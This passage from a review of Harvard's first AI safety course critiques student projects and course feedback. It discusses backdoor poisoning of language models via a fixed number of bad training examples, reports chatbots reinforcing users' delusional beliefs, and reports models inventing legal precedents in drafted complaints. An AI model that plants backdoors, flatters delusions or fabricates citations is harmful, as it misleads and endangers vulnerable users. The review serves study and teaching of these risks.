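The 3.60% figure applies to one model and one training set-up, and the percentage may not be what matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 while the course was running, concluded that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. In a set of 1,000 examples, 3.6% is 36. If only the number matters, 36 might also be enough in a set of 100,000, where they make up 0.036%. To test this, the students would have had to vary the size of the training set as well as the rate, and their abstract mentions only the rate.

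The October study did vary both, in experiments on the same Llama model. It also found that the order of the data matters and that enough later training on clean data almost removes the backdoor. This weakens the students' claim that their project is the first systematic study of its kind, although their many repeated runs remain useful.

### Whether a model can detect a planted concept

The project with the clearest later history is about introspection. Anthropic had reported that its models can sometimes notice when researchers insert a concept into their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) tested for the same ability in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*.

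To get a direction for a concept such as "dust", they recorded the model's activations for that word and subtracted the average for a list of unrelated words. They scaled the result to a vector v of length 1, then changed the activations H at a chosen layer to H + αv, where α sets the strength. Then they asked the model what it noticed. They tried many combinations of layer and strength, and the headline figures come from the best combination for each task.

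| Task | Chance | All settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and name the concept | 0% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Pick it from ten options | 10% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Pick it from two options | 50% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Say whether there was an injection | 50% | 19.6% | 60% |
| Classify its strength | 25% | 18.3% | 70% |

The 20% matches the figure Anthropic reported and shows that a small model can sometimes name the concept, though not that it can do so reliably. With two concepts at once, the model never named both. Averages can fall below chance because incoherent answers count as failures.

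The 70% result for strength is weaker evidence than it seems, because α was always 9 in the best setting, which made "moderate" the correct answer every time. A model that tended to answer "moderate" would do very well there without detecting anything, so the 25% chance level is the wrong comparison.

A revised version, *Detecting the Disturbance*, has much better tests. In a control, the model answered questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" during an injection. The injection pushed it towards "yes" in general, which could fully explain its apparent success at yes-or-no detection. In the new tests, the model had to identify which of ten sentences contained the injection, or which of two had the stronger one. It did far better than chance at both, but only when the injection came in the early layers. In the first version, judgements of strength had improved in the later layers, and this reversal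 is another reason to distrust the 70%.

The revision also suggests why early layers matter. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between words) in the next layer picked out the right sentence from five. But the model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. Its provisional answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The disturbance faded over these layers, and an injection near the end left too few layers to affect the reply. This looks more like ordinary detection of something unusual than a special capacity for self-knowledge, which is also the paper's interpretation.

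Later results depend on what counts as introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats it as a model's ability to reason about its own behaviour, and finds that leading models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider could not infer. The ability varies across models and tasks. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) cites the students' revised paper.

### Chatbots and delusional beliefs

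In *AI-induced psychosis*, Chung, Liu and colleagues reproduced and extended Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis*, a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions. They use the phrase in a non-clinical sense, for a chatbot gradually reinforcing a user's delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Grok-3 played nine users with such beliefs, each talking to four models for twelve turns, and GPT-4o rated how far the replies confirmed the delusions. Kimi-K2-Thinking confirmed them least, but every model did so to some extent. The students also simulated nine equally intense users with realistic goals, such as founding a company. The models' replies drifted further from their starting point with the delusional users.

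They then tried three remedies on GPT-4o. Periodic reality checks, which they call grounding, cut the average rating by 47%, from 1.95 to 1.04. Instructions to behave like a therapist cut it by 29%. Combining both with summaries of the user's beliefs cut it by 39%, but the difference between the combination and grounding alone is small enough to be due to chance.

The poster gives the rating scale as 1 to 5, which can't be right. The ratings average 1.04, so on that scale nearly all of them would be 1 and their standard deviation could be at most 0.4, but the poster reports 1.13. The scale probably began at 0, in which case the 47% makes sense.

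The comparison is good evidence that a simple reminder changes what GPT-4o writes to a simulated user. It can't show whether real people would become less deluded. GPT-4o also rated its own replies, and the roughly 400 ratings are not fully independent because they come from conversations with the same nine characters.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) used human raters and found that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier and tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer, and a longer history made them intervene more strongly. The students had tested their remedies only on a model from the riskier group, so grounding may help much less with a model that already intervenes.

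### Invented cases in legal complaints

People who go to court without a lawyer may not be able to tell when a chatbot has made up a legal precedent. In *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, Murphy had five OpenAI models draft complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, under Massachusetts law. The cases involved a tenant suing a landlord, a parent seeking a change in custody, or a person suing over an injury. Murphy used ten stories for each kind of case and ten sets of names and other details for each story, for a total of 1,500 complaints across the five models.

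Murphy looked up each cited case in CourtListener, a free legal database. The share missing from the database ranged from about 5% to over 30%, depending on the model. For GPT-5.1, the most advanced model, it was 5.6%. At that rate, a complaint citing ten cases would have a 44% chance of including at least one invented case, if the errors were independent.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged that fewer than half of the real cases supported the points the complaints cited them for. One complaint asking for a change to a custody order relied on a case in which the court had expressly declined to consider such a change. However, Murphy calls the support figures "suspiciously low" and found that GPT-5-mini sometimes required too exact a match.

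The figures for invented cases are more reliable, though a gap in the database or an oddly formatted citation would also count as an invented case. The 1,500 complaints are based on only thirty stories, all of which GPT-5.1 wrote. The instructions asked for relevant case law, but a complaint only has to state the facts and the remedy sought, so a chatbot that left out the citations might avoid much of the danger. Murphy says the drafts were far better than people could write without a lawyer, but the study did not compare them with any human drafts.

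The question has since become more pressing. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI was widely available to 16.94% afterwards. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the rise, and the data cover federal courts, while Murphy's complaints were for state courts.

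Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* introduces a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs for testing whether AI can catch false citations. It separates errors that a database search can find, such as a case that does not exist, from errors that require reading the court's opinion. The same distinction appeared in Murphy's study, where looking up a case was fairly easy but judging whether it supported the argument was not.

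## How the materials were judged and used

### What the students' ratings can tell

The course staff published the full evaluation report for fall 2025, including the anonymous comments (Harvard, 2025). Of the 65 students listed, 44 (68%) returned forms, but many left questions blank. Only 35 students (54% of the class) rated the course overall, and 23 of them gave it 5 (excellent) on a scale that starts at 1 (unsatisfactory).

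| Question | Answers | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Course materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Instructor's accessibility outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |

Missing answers probably don't explain the high overall rating. For the whole class to average 3.99, the 30 students who gave no overall rating would have had to rate the course about 3.5 on average. That test is too strict, because other courses in the department have missing answers too.

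Self-selection is a bigger problem. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form for a class of about 70. Homework Zero then favoured those keen enough to fine-tune a model during their summer holidays. The ratings are good evidence that well-prepared students who badly wanted to take the course enjoyed it. They give little evidence of how it would suit an average computer science student, and none of how much anyone learned, because the rating form collects only opinions.

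The materials rating also covers things outsiders don't have access to. Four of the handful of comments under that heading praise Perusall, where students discussed the readings privately.

The workload was light for a graduate course. Students estimated they spent about five and a half hours a week on it outside class, and of the 32 who answered, ten found it easy or very easy and five found it difficult. One student complained that with more than 150 pages of reading, people start skimming early. Reading 150 pages of research closely takes longer than five and a half hours, so anyone who wants to do all the reading at home will need more time than the students spent.

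### Praise and complaints

More than half of the comments on the course's strengths mention the speakers. Students also liked the choice of readings and the emphasis on projects. Of 32 students, 18 said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". Their views of AI changed in different ways. One student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem, while another took misalignment a little more seriously but still expected the main harms to be job losses, scams and cyberattacks.

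Most complaints were about organisation. The projects were not on the syllabus at the start, requirements changed with less than a week to go, and students had to keep track of Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a separate website. One student objected that Barak changed topics and readings less than a week before class, while another liked that he assigned papers published that same week. Both comments help explain why the archived schedule has so many gaps.

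One student called the feedback thorough, while another wrote "Barely any feedback". Several wanted problem sets or more technical lectures, and one called the class "Fake, but in an interesting way", with more talk about machine learning than instruction in it. Another student, though, listed "very technical" among its strengths. Some of this disagreement was probably unavoidable, since half the class were undergraduates and the rest ranged from master's to doctoral students.

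### What Barak and Rinberg thought

In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, which he posted two days after the fourth lecture, Barak already worried that students learn less when a class gets too philosophical and they have too little hands-on work. He compared the course to a tasting menu and thought weekly homework would be hard to fit into something so broad, but he wasn't sure he wanted to narrow it.

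Barak was happier with the student experiments. He had worried that groups would have too little time to produce anything, but he found even the failures useful, since researchers usually hear only about the finished product. The online comments on the readings showed him what confused people. Remote guests also worked better than he had feared, because the students sat together in one room and he could carry the microphone to them. He managed time less well. In the fourth lecture, an exercise in which students wrote their own specifications for how an AI model should behave ran so long that he postponed the experiment and moved material on catastrophic risks to 16 October.

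After the semester, Rinberg wrote about what he would change, for people who might want to start a similar course. He would start the final projects before November, hand out grading rubrics with the assignments and check a bit more strictly that students do the reading. The weekly experiments took a lot of work and earned no credit, so he would give the groups more guidance and let the presentation count for extra credit or replace the midterm project.

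That midterm project is perhaps the easiest part to copy. Students recreated a result from one of five papers and added a small twist, such as a different model or dataset. Rinberg reasoned that a good assignment is hard to do but easy to check, and a grader can quickly compare a reproduced graph with the original. The twist was meant to stop students from just running a coding agent on the paper's published code. He warned that AI tools might eventually make this too easy as well. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so a teacher should try the assignment on a current one before assigning it.

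He also thinks academics can help by finding out when safety methods stop working, since many AI safety papers, as he describes them, amount to "we tried a thing and it worked".

Rinberg's post offers advice and links to Homework Zero, the interest form, instructions and rubrics for both projects, and a long list of project ideas. About five groups chose a project from the list. He counts about 23 final projects, although the public page has abstracts for only 19. Barak reimbursed up to roughly $50 per group for the midterm project and $500 for the final one. With 23 projects, the final round could have cost at most $11,500. Most groups spent far less than their allowance.

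Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The course had four teaching fellows, and most project groups wanted to meet Rinberg, who had to limit each group to thirty minutes. According to two comments in the evaluation, one teaching fellow did most of the work. Rinberg expects later versions to need less effort now that the structure exists. He also argues that the course would be worthwhile without famous guests. He may be right, but nobody has tested this, and Harvard's students praised the speakers most.

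Rinberg describes the students' criticisms as "fairly mild and limited", based partly on a second survey that 21 of 69 students answered and ChatGPT summarised for him. The second survey adds little, because many of the same people may have answered both and summaries tend to tone down the angriest comments. The Harvard report includes the comments in full.

### What changed in the second year

Some of the changes in 2026 match earlier feedback. A student had wanted more of the technical material from the second week, and Barak added inference to the lecture on model training. Students had complained that nothing was on Canvas, and the course used it in 2026. The two former students on the new teaching staff had also experienced the first year's confusion.

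It is unclear whether Rinberg's main recommendations took effect. The notes published by late November 2026 don't show when the final projects began, whether students had the rubrics in advance or whether the experiments earned credit.

### Barak's job at OpenAI

The 2025 website has a notice headed "Potential conflict of interest", in which Barak says that he is a member of OpenAI's technical staff and promises that the class will discuss models from several companies. He encourages students to use several in their own work, and invites anyone with concerns to contact him, the other course staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He says he would consider it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

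In his September post, Barak listed the conflict among the things he was unsure about. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, and he knew its methods best, including deliberative alignment and the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Aaron Scher, a commenter, was surprised, because other AI safety programmes attract speakers from across the field and cold emails often work. Ryan Kidd offered to help. Barak replied by naming seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one each from Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. He explained that his "hit rate" was higher at OpenAI and that he had a better idea of who there would suit the class.

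This eases concerns about OpenAI more than concerns about the AI industry. Four of the seven worked for OpenAI's competitors, three for specialist AI safety organisations, and none for a university or a government. The archived schedule names ten guests, four of them from OpenAI. For the sessions on content policies and economic impacts, the only guest it names is an OpenAI employee, and AI companies have a strong interest in what people think about those subjects.

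The schedule probably leaves some speakers out. It lists guests for five of the thirteen sessions, but Rinberg writes that most lectures relied heavily on guests. One student praised "the economists' presentations", in the plural, and another mentioned speakers from METR, which has no session on the schedule. The balance of speakers may therefore have been better or worse than the schedule suggests.

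A student thanked Barak for providing OpenAI credits, which may be one reason so many of the published experiments use OpenAI models to write or grade their data. Barak also thought the students' discussion of model specifications might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's Model Spec.

Barak wrote that the students would tell him in the end how well he had handled the conflict. But Harvard's evaluation form had no question about it, so students had to bring it up themselves. One student, without naming OpenAI, wrote at length that the course took the industry's safety work "as gospel", even though much of it is speculative, and that there should have been far more time to question the guests. The same passage appears under two of the form's questions, so both copies almost certainly came from one student. Others valued the industry connection. In the first set of notes, by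 Chooi, Siwek and Wang, Chooi gives Barak's industry expertise as a reason for enrolling, and a student wrote in the evaluation that they liked getting a sense of the conversations inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

The critical student also objected, partly in capital letters, that almost every class went on YouTube, which is "one way to make sure discussions will never become too controversial." On the form, 27 of 29 students agreed that they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, and two disagreed. That suggests recording silenced few people, although students who felt uneasy may also have been less willing to fill in the form. The objection still deserves attention because the recordings, though useful to outsiders, could make the course worse for the people in the room. According to the website, outside speakers could decline to be recorded, but it listed no similar choice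 for students. The 2026 notes for three of the first six lectures have no video link at the top. All three lectures had guest speakers, who may not have wanted a video published, or the videos may just have been delayed.

Readers of Rinberg's post argued about OpenAI more directly. One pointed to a statement on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, and compared the danger to building mirror life, hypothetical bacteria made from mirror-image molecules. The commenter feared that a course so close to OpenAI would brush such concerns aside and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies. The fear about short-term harms doesn't fit the schedule, which had whole sessions on recursive self-improvement and on scheming. The fear that the course would brush concerns aside is harder to dismiss, because a class can study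 an intelligence explosion for three hours without asking whether the instructor's employer should be trying to cause one.

Another reader thought working with OpenAI was acceptable if the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider the AI companies' conduct highly irresponsible, and was inclined to trust Barak on this. That reader worried more that people with stronger fears about AI rarely get to teach such a course, because computer science departments seldom hire them.

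The economics lecture no longer depended on an OpenAI speaker in 2026, but the preparation that year may have made the conflict worse. Barak assigned an essay of his own that favours wide distribution of AI and narrow safety restrictions. Whatever its merits, that position suits a company that sells access to AI. Barak opens the essay by stating that his opinions are his own and do not represent OpenAI or Harvard.

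### Who uses the materials outside Harvard

On LessWrong, Barak's posts about running the course attracted much more attention than the students' work. Readers vote posts up or down, and established members' votes count for more. *Learnings* had 101 points and four comments around 1 October 2025. LessWrong's *CS 2881r* page shows that by 30 October it had 106 points and six comments, and the call for suggestions had 53 points and 23 comments. The notes on the opening lecture had 15 points by then, Pepe's experiment had 12 and the notes on recursive self-improvement had four. None of these three student posts had any comments. In a copy of the page from May 2026, the scores for Pepe's experiment and the notes on recursive self-improvement were unchanged, and Çakar's long notes on security had three points.

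People may have read the notes despite the low scores, because someone who finds them through the course website has no reason to vote. YouTube's view counts would be another measure of attention, but neither measure can show whether people did the reading or tried the homework.

A few people have gone further and recommended the materials. In the comments on *Learnings*, a reader told Barak that they had added the curriculum to the self-study list on AISafety, a website of resources for people entering the field. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, wrote under Rinberg's post that the organisation would be excited to see more universities run the seminar. The grantmaker invited faculty and graduate students to fill in a form and said the funder might help with administrative costs. There is no public record of anyone taking up the offer.

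The best evidence from another university is the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) on mathematics for AI safety, which Yevgeny Liokumovich taught in Toronto from September to December 2026. It links to Barak's course under "Lecture notes from similar courses", alongside courses by Roger Grosse at Toronto and Lionel Levine at Cornell. Barak's course is not in the separate list of suggested readings, so the link is a recommendation for students who want more.

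The Toronto course covers some of the same ground, such as model training, jailbreaks and interpretability, as any survey of the field would. It differs most where Barak chose an empirical approach. Liokumovich spends one week on agency and decision theory, which is close to what a LessWrong commenter had asked Barak to include, and another on mathematical guarantees of safety.

There is much less evidence that the materials were used. Rinberg says he had begun talking to people who wanted to set up similar courses, but he doesn't name them. There is no firm evidence that another university or a study group has taught from the Harvard materials. The clearest case of use in research is the October 2026 paper on introspection that cites the revised version of Hahami and colleagues' final project. There is no known comparable citation of the lecture notes or the experiment reports on LessWrong.
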